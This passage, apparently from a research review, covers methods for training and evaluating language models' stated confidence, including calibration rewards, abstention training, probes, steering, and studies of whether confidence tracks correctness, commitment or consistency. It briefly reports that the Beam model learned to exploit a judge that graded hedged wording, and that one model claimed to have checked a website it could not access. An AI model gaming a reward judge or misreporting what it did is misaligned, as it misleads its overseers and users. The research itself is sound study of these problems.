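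On HotpotQA itself, RLCR improved both the level of confidence and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE was 0.03, against 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and AUROC was 0.69 against 0.50, with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers then tested the model on recall without any paragraphs, and repeated the experiment with a model trained on mathematics:

| Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
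|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | TriviaQA | 58.3% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | TriviaQA | 61.0% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
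| Mathematics | Right answers only | SimpleQA | 15.2% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | SimpleQA | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

On TriviaQA, the HotpotQA-trained model's confidence markers were well calibrated and separated right from wrong answers about as well as those of larger reasoning models, although it had not been trained to answer trivia questions from memory alone. Even training on mathematics produced useful markers for trivia.

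On SimpleQA, however, the HotpotQA-trained model still averaged about 46% confidence but was right 12% of the time. If it had stated 12% confidence for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.11, less than half of the 0.24 it got. Its AUROC of 0.60 is above chance, but Zeng and colleagues got 0.61 to 0.63 from small instruct and reasoning models just by prompting them. RLCR training on mathematics lowered stated confidence on SimpleQA but left discrimination at about chance.

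Grading errors may have made stated confidence look worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than it was. Zeng and colleagues' models, with two to four times as many parameters, answered only 5 to 7% of SimpleQA correctly, so the 7B model's 12% is suspiciously high. The grader, Llama-3.1-8B, is a small language model and probably accepted some wrong answers. If half of the answers it accepted were wrong and their confidence was typical of wrong answers, a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.60.

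The HotpotQA-trained model's average confidence adapts little to the difficulty of the test set. On CommonsenseQA, an easy multiple-choice set, the model was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of about 61%. Its accuracy was 79 percentage points higher than on SimpleQA, but its average confidence was only about 15 points higher. A stated confidence of 50% from this model could accompany an answer that is probably wrong or one that is almost certainly right, depending on the kind of question.

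Separate confidence models had the same difficulty. The researchers trained another 7B model to predict whether the ordinary reinforcement learning model's answers were right. One version gave low scores on both SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. Its ECE on SimpleQA was only 0.06, far better than RLCR's 0.34, largely because low scores suit very hard questions. On CommonsenseQA, the low scores resulted in an ECE of 0.42.

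In one published SimpleQA example, the question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud, and both models got it wrong. The model trained only for right answers gave Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, after writing in its analysis that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography. The second response is clearly less misleading, but its analysis also included a claim that the society's website had no information on the winner, although the model had no access to the website.

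### What produces the improvement

The improvement could come from the reward or from the written analysis that precedes the marker. To separate them, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis at test time, which left responses averaging 113 tokens on HotpotQA. The model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on average across the six other datasets. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had ECEs of 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the others even with the analysis added, so most of the gain came from the reward.

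To test whether the analysis contains information about correctness that the rest of the response lacks, they also trained classifiers to predict correctness, some from ordinary responses and some from RLCR responses with the confidence number removed. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR text, but 7B classifiers did about equally well with either. The larger classifiers can apparently find the signs of error in the solution itself. These were HotpotQA questions with paragraphs attached, where a missing paragraph is visible evidence that an answer may be wrong, and recall questions don't provide that evidence.

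A model trained to state its confidence can still contradict itself across attempts. If it answers 1871 in one attempt and 1874 in another, its confidence in the two years should not add up to more than 100%. Researchers tested this by sampling many answers to each question and adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the sums were close to 100% after RLCR. On unfamiliar datasets, they often exceeded 100%, though by less than after ordinary training.

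The method also worked with other models, but less well on the training task. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.58 with both OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains were larger on the other datasets, where the average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65 with OLMo and from 0.62 to 0.71 with Qwen3. Those averages combine recall with mathematics, science and common sense, so the mix of easy and hard datasets may account for some of the difference.

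Training a model on one subject can cause errors in others. Before applying RLCR to mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned one version on 500 of the model's own solutions, followed by DeepSeek-R1's analyses of possible errors. This raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60 on SimpleQA and from 0.67 to 0.72 on TriviaQA. But the model sometimes found the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Average accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this brought it back up to 49.8%.

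### The same reward on closed-book questions

Guo and colleagues applied the quadratic reward to factual questions and got larger reductions in overconfidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

This was more than a general reduction in confidence, because the markers also separated right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier score was 0.166, while a constant marker equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.230. Some of that separation could come from the model recognizing which dataset a question belongs to. Without retrieval, accuracy in the team's tests ranged from 5.6% on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, to 54.8% on TriviaQA. If the calibration test had a similar mix, knowing the dataset alone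 would improve the Brier score by about 0.03, roughly half of the advantage over a constant marker. The rest would have to come from differences among questions within a dataset. The researchers also report that the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers widened with training.

The shares of overconfident errors are less certain than the ECE. After training, 34.9% of wrong answers still had confidence above 50% in one evaluation, compared with 3.2% in another. The paper defines its error categories by stated confidence, but it also describes a language model that sorts errors by their reasoning text and ignores the stated confidence. The sorting method may explain part of the difference between the two results.

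Training with the quadratic reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.036 and raised the share of exactly matching answers from 24.5% to 27.4%. Two simpler methods did less well. Temperature scaling, which fits a correction to the untrained model's confidence, reduced ECE only to between 0.166 and 0.185, and more than half of the wrong answers still had confidence above 50%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate suitable confidence labels removed most of these high-confidence errors but lowered the share of matching answers to between 21.1% and 22.4%.

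The team then used the marker to decide when to search for evidence. The trained model searched on 48.1% of questions and answered 41.6% correctly. The untrained model reached 25.9% with no searches and 28.4% when it searched every time. On TriviaQA, searching every time lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 54.8% to 43.0%, presumably because poor search results displaced facts it had learned in training. The trained and untrained models also used different search policies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of the marker. But when the researchers prompted the untrained model for the same kind of confidence score, it searched on only 13.1% of questions and answered 21.8% correctly.

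### Changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after training to find out whether it had learned a new way of judging answers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, to see which confidence digit each layer favored. Before training, the model ended with most of the probability on high digits whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low digits for wrong answers and made confidence in right answers somewhat less extreme.

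Next they compared the geometry of the activations at the marker before and after training, using a similarity score on which 1.0 means the same geometry. The score stayed close to 1.0 in every layer. Training changed the word probabilities much more at the confidence digit than at a typical word of the reasoning. They conclude from these results that the untrained model already had a weak internal signal related to confidence, and that training mainly taught it to express that signal.

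The conclusion is plausible, but these measurements alone can't establish it. A confidence score needs only one direction in the activations, and a similarity score for the whole arrangement could stay near 1.0 even if that direction changed. Similar geometry also doesn't show that the original signal predicted correctness. The probability of each reasoning word changed little, but there are so many of these words that together they account for most of the total change. The model may therefore have learned to reason slightly differently as well as to report its confidence differently.

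### Training only the marker

Another way to keep a calibration reward from damaging answers is to apply it only to the confidence statement. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward based on the logarithmic score. According to Wang and colleagues, the method starts from a model already trained to answer correctly and tunes its confidence without changing its reasoning, so the model can't increase its reward by answering wrongly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration, including on unfamiliar tasks without further training. A model could match its confidence to its accuracy more closely, however, without getting better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

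Damani and colleagues tested a similar design with the squared error in place of the logarithm. On HotpotQA it reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.08 but raised AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. On the other datasets ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.25, and AUROC rose to 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. In this version, training the marker separately mainly corrected the overall level of confidence. The researchers suggest that learning to answer and to judge answers together may help both, or that a model already trained for right answers has become too uniform to be a good starting point.

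Training only a model's stated confidence can change its reasoning, because both depend on the same weights. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer each GSM8K arithmetic problem ten times and used the share of right answers as the confidence label. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels alone, with no examples of good reasoning.

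After training, about 20% of the model's responses contained self-checking phrases such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%, and responses with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the original model's average. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. AUROC also rose on harder mathematics (from 0.50 to 0.63) and on multiple-choice science questions (from 0.54 to 0.73), but it barely changed on the harder mathematics for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model.

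A control model trained on random labels had an ECE 0.05 higher than the properly trained model, its responses averaged 49 tokens shorter, and its accuracy was about two points lower. Its ECE was roughly 0.11, half the original model's, while its accuracy and response length were nearly the same as the original's. It seems that almost any confidence training can lower inflated stated confidence, but the extra checking depended on labels that reflected difficulty. These questions came from mathematics and science, where checking helps more than it does with recall.

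### Markers stuck on a few values

Calibration training can also fail because the model rarely states the numbers it should learn to state. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the push on a marker is πᵢ × (uᵢ − J), where πᵢ is how often the model already writes that marker. A calibration reward raises an accurate marker's uᵢ above the average J, so training favors it, but the push is weak if the model rarely writes that marker.

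Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right and the model writes either "95%" or "20%" as its confidence. If it writes "20%" half the time, the push towards that marker is 0.14. If it writes "20%" only once in fifty responses, the push is 0.011, about thirteen times weaker. If the right marker appears only once in a thousand responses, a group of 32 responses, the size Damani and colleagues used, will usually not contain it, so training on that group can't reinforce it.

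This would explain why ECE fell but AUROC did not rise when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. The number of distinct confidence values per question stayed low throughout training, and the model mostly shifted probability among a few values it used often. Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B learned to use the full range of values on HotpotQA. That model had no earlier instruction training, which may have left its confidence less fixed, and RLCR also helped Qwen3-8B less in their own HotpotQA experiment. But the two studies used different training questions, so the starting model may not be the only reason their results differed.

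Wang and colleagues' solution, called CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response's confidence label is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, its right answers are labeled 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The labels still average 30%, so they remain calibrated for the question as a whole while distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

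The model answers many questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, so 61% of the confidence labels would be exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore sample equal numbers of responses for each label. They also train the model on the reasoning and answers of correct responses only, but on the confidence labels of all responses, so it practises expressing doubt without imitating incorrect solutions.

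Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks for all five methods tested, with similar accuracy. Half of the benchmarks are mathematical. The others include factual sets, but an average over all 16 is weak evidence about hard recall. The method also depends on the model having some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. If a model is equally confident whether it answers 1871 or 1874, it cannot learn when to say 65% and when to say 15%, and the best it can do is state 30% for both.

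### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* distinguishes a hard question from a bad attempt by training the model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The reward compares the first number with the share of attempts at the question that were right, and the second with whether that particular attempt was right.

If three of ten attempts to date the botanist's death are right, the target for the confidence marker before reasoning is 30% in all ten responses. The target for the marker after reasoning is 100% for the three right answers and 0% for the seven wrong ones. Using 30% for the later marker too would teach the model to state how hard the question is and ignore anything it noticed while answering. Using individual outcomes for the earlier marker is less harmful because they average 30%, but it makes training noisier.

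Finlay and colleagues at Cohere, who developed the method, compared it with several single-marker methods under the same training conditions. For a 7B model on a mathematics set, the method's ECE was 52.5% lower than the best alternative's. It also had the best AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. It had the best ECE and Brier score on TriviaQA, but the researchers describe it only as competitive on SimpleQA.

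We would expect that pattern if the later marker relies on evidence from the reasoning, because recall questions seldom provide such evidence. It would be useful to measure the difference between the two markers on SimpleQA. If the two hardly differ, or if the difference doesn't predict which answers are right, the reasoning is contributing nothing to the marker.

### Training the model to decline

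Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" instead of stating its confidence as a number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection did this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

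Beam rarely declined to answer at first, and reinforcement learning can't reward a response that never occurs. Reflection therefore fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals. To find questions Beam couldn't answer, Reflection sampled an earlier version 16 times at each of six reasoning settings and looked for questions that produced only refusals and wrong answers. For reinforcement learning, it chose questions where different attempts earned different rewards. The questions were short and closed-book, such as what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened a studio in Greenwich Village.

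Training reduced wrong answers, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable. It also made longer reasoning less likely to turn a declined question into a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, Beam at high reasoning effort gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it had declined at low effort. Afterwards the figure was 12%. The held-out test had only 117 questions, but Reflection also tracked Beam on 600 questions from AA-Omniscience and saw fewer wrong answers among those it didn't get right. That benchmark's index is the training reward on a different scale, so Beam had been trained to make the same decision that the benchmark scores.

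An earlier version of the reward had five levels, from highest to lowest: confident correct answers, hedged correct answers, refusals, hedged wrong answers, and confident wrong answers. A judge model had to infer confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection returned to three levels and counted hedged answers as refusals. A numerical confidence marker avoids the problem because a program can score it without interpreting prose.

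Learning when to decline doesn't teach a model to state good probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the same three rewards, then told it never to decline and asked for its confidence. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61, above the 0.50 of ordinary training but below RLCR's 0.69, and its ECE was still 0.31. Under this reward, a model only needs to know whether its answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, so it gains nothing from telling a 5% chance from a 45% chance.

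The "uncertain" tag that Guo and colleagues trained a model to use has the same limitation. A right answer scored 5 points without the tag and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the tag and 0 with it, so using the tag gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a tag rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may have come from finishing in the right format, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

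Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to apply any threshold for answering. The prompt stated a threshold t between 0 and 1 and a matching penalty for wrong answers, and the model had to decide whether to answer. The model did not learn to do this, as its refusals hardly depended on t and it declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

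Their alternative was to have the model state a confidence p and let a program decline whenever p is below a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining earns 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns p from the thresholds at which the program accepts it and p − p² from the others, for a total of 2p − p². A wrong one earns −p + p − p² = −p². This is the quadratic reward again. A model trained with it is in effect learning when to decline at every threshold, so the user can choose a threshold afterwards to suit how harmful errors are.

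Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with this approach. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was then similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is evidence that caution learned on mathematics can carry over to recalling hard facts. But a model could get the same calibration error by stating low confidence on every question, so the result doesn't show that the model's confidence is higher on the few questions it answers correctly.

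## What the marker reports about the model

When a model gives 1871 as the year of the botanist's death and adds "Confidence: 95%", the number could mean three things. Its plain meaning is a 95% chance that 1871 is correct. It could instead reflect commitment, or how likely the model is to keep 1871 if it can still withdraw it. Or it could reflect output consistency, meaning that the model would answer 1871 nearly every time it was asked.

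The confidence marker could reflect how likely the answer is to be correct, how committed the model is to it, or how consistently the model gives it. All three are high for a well-learned fact, so an ordinary benchmark can't distinguish them. If the marker reflects correctness, it should be best at separating right answers from wrong ones. If it reflects commitment, it should be best at separating answers the model later keeps from those it withdraws. If it reflects consistency, it should be best at separating answers the model repeats from those that vary.

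### Confidence and the decision to keep an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind compared the predictions about correctness and commitment on the same answers. The design comes from experiments in which a rat picks a side according to a mixture of odors, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves and starts again. For language models, it has three steps, each in a separate request:

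1. The model answers a question. Reasoning models write a trace first.
2. The model sees the question, its answer and any trace, and chooses one of ten phrases for how likely the answer is to be correct. Nothing so far mentions the possibility of withdrawing it.
3. The model sees the same material, without its rating, and either commits to the answer, which then goes to a fictitious user, or abstains. The standard prompt warns that some questions have no correct option and recommends caution.

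Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings and subtracted one from the other:

gap = AUROC(committed or abstained) − AUROC(right or wrong)

The reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B with thinking on. Each answered questions from SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and two sets of difficult academic questions, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. All but HLE were multiple choice. Confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median gap of 0.16.

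The markers were only modestly informative about correctness. For Gemini 3 Flash, their AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.64 on SimpleQA and between 0.62 and 0.68 on the other sets. For Qwen3, it was 0.70 on MMLU-Pro and 0.64 on SuperGPQA but only 0.54 on SimpleQA, the one set that mainly tests recall.

SimpleQA was also easier here than in its original form because each question had four options, and a language model had written the wrong ones. For the question about who received the Frank Rosenblatt Award, one wrong option was "Golden Gate". These results are therefore about recognizing a fact among alternatives.

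### How a gap can arise without a commitment signal

Whether a model will keep its answer may be easier to predict than whether the answer is correct. The same model rates the answer and keeps or changes it, while correctness depends on a fact outside the model.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence marker of 80%, and 40 of them are right. It gives another 50 answers a marker of 40%, and 20 of them are right. These markers are perfectly calibrated. If the model then keeps every answer marked 80% and withdraws every answer marked 40%, the markers predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because 20 right answers have the lower marker and 10 wrong ones have the higher. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.29, well above the median in the study, even though the markers contain only an estimate of correctness.

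Kumaran addresses this problem with a residual analysis. The main version covers four models without reasoning traces, on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. Answer-token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. On SimpleQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for the confidence phrases.

The analysis fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer-token probability, then subtracts the predicted confidence from the actual one to get a residual. For example, if two answers have the same token probability, the line might predict 80% confidence for both. If the model states 95% for one and 65% for the other, their residuals are +15 and −15 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, these residuals should predict neither correctness nor commitment.

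Stated confidence predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). It therefore reflects something that influences or accompanies the later decision to commit but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

The residual may reflect a mistaken estimate of correctness rather than readiness to commit. A model might mistake an obscure botanist for a more familiar one, overestimate its chance of being right, and keep its answer for the same reason. The mistake would raise both the rating and the likelihood of commitment, so the residual would predict commitment even if the rating reflected only the model's estimate of correctness. The analysis can't distinguish this from a separate commitment signal.

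Kumaran also points to cases where the residual predicted correctness worse than chance. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the AUROC fell from 0.533 for the full stated confidence to 0.410 for the residual. The full stated confidence was barely correlated with correctness, so subtracting a part that is positively correlated would tend to leave a remainder with a slight negative correlation. The reversal may therefore come from the subtraction.

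Researchers could better separate the two explanations by telling a model, before it rates its answer, that a mistake would have serious consequences. This would not change the chance that 1871 is right, so the rating should stay the same if it estimates correctness and fall if it reflects readiness to commit. Kumaran varied the caution in the prompt, but only in the third step, after the model had given its rating. Without that caution, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, and stated confidence still predicted commitment better than correctness.

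The residual analysis is weaker for reasoning models. Token probabilities were available for only seven of the 16 combinations, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of those seven. By the end of a long trace, a model has often settled on its answer and gives it a probability near 1 whether it is right or wrong, so Kumaran usually measured the probability after 95% of the trace. After the parts related to this probability and to correctness were removed, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But the token probability was a poor guide to correctness, so removing it would probably make little difference.

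### Activations in Gemma 4

Kumaran also looked for the two signals inside Gemma 4 31B, with thinking turned off, by training linear probes (simple classifiers) on the model's internal activations. One probe predicted whether a SimpleQA answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later commit to it. Both used activations from the position immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain.

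The best AUROC was 0.94 for the decision and only about 0.66 for correctness. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, they were 0.68 and 0.53. Much of the information about the decision therefore emerged later. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Along the decision direction, the answers formed two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% of cases in which the model later abstained. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.64.

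The model thus seems to have largely decided whether to keep or withdraw its answer before anyone asked it to decide. This makes it more plausible that a confidence marker draws on something like commitment. But the comparison between the probes is uneven in the same way as the comparison between the AUROCs. A model's activations can contain nearly everything that determines its next decision, but they can indicate correctness only as far as the model has information about the fact.

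To test for a causal link, Kumaran used activation steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations and measuring how its behavior changes. The direction was the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence at the moment of decision made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, probably because the model seldom abstained anyway.

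The steering test shows that steering along a direction associated with stated confidence can change the model's decision, which is more than a correlation. Like the residual analysis, it does not establish whether this direction represents readiness to commit or a belief about being right. The tested model also wrote no reasoning trace. The trace-editing experiments showed that a trace can substantially change stated confidence, and it might also change how confidence relates to commitment.

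### Confidence as a cause of abstention

In an earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence at all when they abstain. They gave four instruct models the same 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions twice. The models first had to choose one of four answers, so that the researchers could measure their confidence, and then could abstain as a fifth option.

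The researchers modeled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Difficulty is a score based on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over repeated runs. A negative β₁ means that higher confidence makes abstention less likely, and the confidence at which the chance reaches 50% acts as the model's threshold. With invented values of β₀ = 4 and β₁ = −8, and difficulty left out, the threshold is 0.5. The model would abstain from 83% of answers at 30% confidence and from 17% at 70% confidence.

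Confidence based on token probabilities had roughly ten times the effect on abstention of the alternatives the researchers considered, such as question topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict abstention in all four models after accounting for token probability. Kumaran later found the same pattern with a separate decision to commit.

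To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a high-confidence direction. The model abstained less when they strengthened this direction and more when they strengthened the opposite one. However, they built the direction from trials that differed in the margin between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, which would make part of the result true by construction.

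In a final phase, models were instructed to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. Varying the threshold changed how often they abstained, as expected if models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer. This method can still fail on hard factual questions, because it depends on confidence tracking correctness.

### Delegating questions to a teammate

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a way to test self-knowledge without asking for a confidence marker. In its delegation game, a model answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The model sees examples of the teammate's earlier results, so it can judge when to delegate. A model that recognizes which questions it can't answer should score higher in the game than when it answers everything itself.

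Eight of 11 models achieved a reliable gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The sets differ in format as well as subject, because GPQA normally has answer options and SimpleQA does not. So the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded when given options, and the game was much harder on GPQA without them. Seeing the possible answers apparently helps a model judge whether it knows the right one.

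This is another reason to be cautious about multiple-choice SimpleQA in the commitment studies. It also means that the difference between GPQA and SimpleQA isn't just reasoning versus recall.

Accuracy gains depend on more than self-knowledge. GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku delegated too many. Some models also changed their answers between the initial test and the game. These changes reduced accuracy more on free-answer factual questions, where a new guess is almost always wrong.

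To reduce the influence of these factors, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right in the initial test. A score of 1 means perfect choices and 0 means no relation. The highest score was 0.32, and the four question sets differed less on this measure than on accuracy gains. A hypothetical model that got 50 of 100 questions right in the initial test could score 0.32 by choosing to answer 33 of those 50 and 17 of the others. It would have useful self-knowledge but still make the wrong choice about a third of the time.

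Some of that self-knowledge may come from features such as question length, so the researchers call 0.32 something of a maximum. Their results suggest that models can have some self-knowledge on factual questions. On SimpleQA, models have some information about what they know but often fail to use it to make profitable decisions.

### Consistency and firm false beliefs

Another explanation is that a model's confidence may reflect how consistent its outputs are. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models made each prediction before answering and wrote no reasoning trace. The predictions show what a model can learn about its own accuracy, although they came from an extra output layer and were not confidence markers in words.

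For a question with M options, the researchers defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They calculated consistency from all the options:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the model's probability for option j. The entropy H is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when all M options are equally likely. Consistency therefore ranges from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability, regardless of which option it is.

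Suppose the botanist actually died in 1874, and the options are 1869, 1871, 1874 and 1880. The model could be in any of these states:

| State of the model | Probability of 1871 | Probability of 1874 | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm true belief | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Firm false belief | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Leans towards the right year | 10% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Leans towards a wrong year | 70% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
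| No idea | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

If confidence follows consistency, the model states the firm false belief with the same complete certainty as the firm true one. It answers 1871 every time and assigns the correct year zero probability, so even a large sample of answers would not reveal the mistake.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the new predictions reached 0.73 on topics held out from the training questions. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on medical questions (0.94 versus 0.81), but more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic (0.99 versus 0.84).

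The likely reason is how much the test questions differed from the training data. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered different specialties. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the prediction came to consistency.

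However, most of the clear evidence that predictions track accuracy comes from arithmetic. On the science and medical sets, predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even when the models had trained on other topics from the same set. This is discouraging for factual recall, where a model's knowledge of one date is little indication of whether it knows another.

Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn two kinds of self-knowledge, one about their consistency and one about their accuracy. Consistency is a property of the model's current state, so the model can use it on any question. Tracking accuracy requires experience of success and failure on similar questions, much as an outside observer might learn that a student is good at algebra. Models learned to use consistency early in training and to track accuracy later. This complements the work of Guo and colleagues, who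 analyzed activations and suggested that calibration training mainly teaches a model to express a signal it already has. If that signal is consistency, a model trained this way could still express high confidence in false beliefs that it holds firmly.

Models can also repeat the same error when asked a free-form question several times. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took two models' answers to 100 TriviaQA questions and compared each with three more answers from the same model. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These numbers are small, but a user who trusted unanimous agreement would have accepted all six errors.

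Stated confidence did much better than agreement among the samples in this test, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790. The marker must therefore have contained more information than this rough measure of consistency, which can take only four values. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that o1-preview's stated confidence on SimpleQA was less well calibrated than the frequency of its most common answer. The two should have been equally well calibrated if stated confidence simply reflected output consistency.

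Consistency probably explains markers only in part. To test what markers add beyond consistency on hard recall, researchers could ask a model each SimpleQA question 20 times and keep only the questions where it always gives the same answer. Within that group, consistency can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so an AUROC above 0.5 for stated confidence would mean that the marker contains other information about correctness. If the AUROC were 0.5, the marker would not help detect errors the model repeats every time.

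### Faithful to the model but wrong about the world

A marker is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, and calibrated if it matches how often answers are right. For example, a model might answer that a botanist died in 1871 and write "Confidence: 100%". That marker is faithful if the model's internal confidence in 1871 is also 100%, even if the year is wrong, but unfaithful if that confidence is split between 1871 and 1874, even if 1871 is right.

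Markers can also be calibrated across many answers without being faithful. If a model gets 12% of SimpleQA right and states 12% confidence in every answer, its markers are perfectly calibrated. But they are not faithful if its internal confidence in most of those answers is high. A training reward based on correctness could encourage this behavior if the model learns that it usually gets questions of this kind wrong.

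Gani and colleagues measured faithfulness throughout reasoning traces by comparing how decisive each step sounded, D, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence in it, C:

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

Both values run from 0 to 1. A step with a decisiveness of 0.8 and an internal confidence of 0.6 therefore scores 0.8. This measures the wording of the reasoning and not a final confidence marker, and the questions test reasoning more than recall. Still, the results illustrate how little faithfulness depends on correctness:

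| Model and questions | Accuracy | Faithfulness, token probabilities | Faithfulness, resampled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, competition mathematics | 86.9% | 0.766 | 0.665 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.742 | 0.660 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, competition mathematics | 62.8% | 0.788 | 0.661 |
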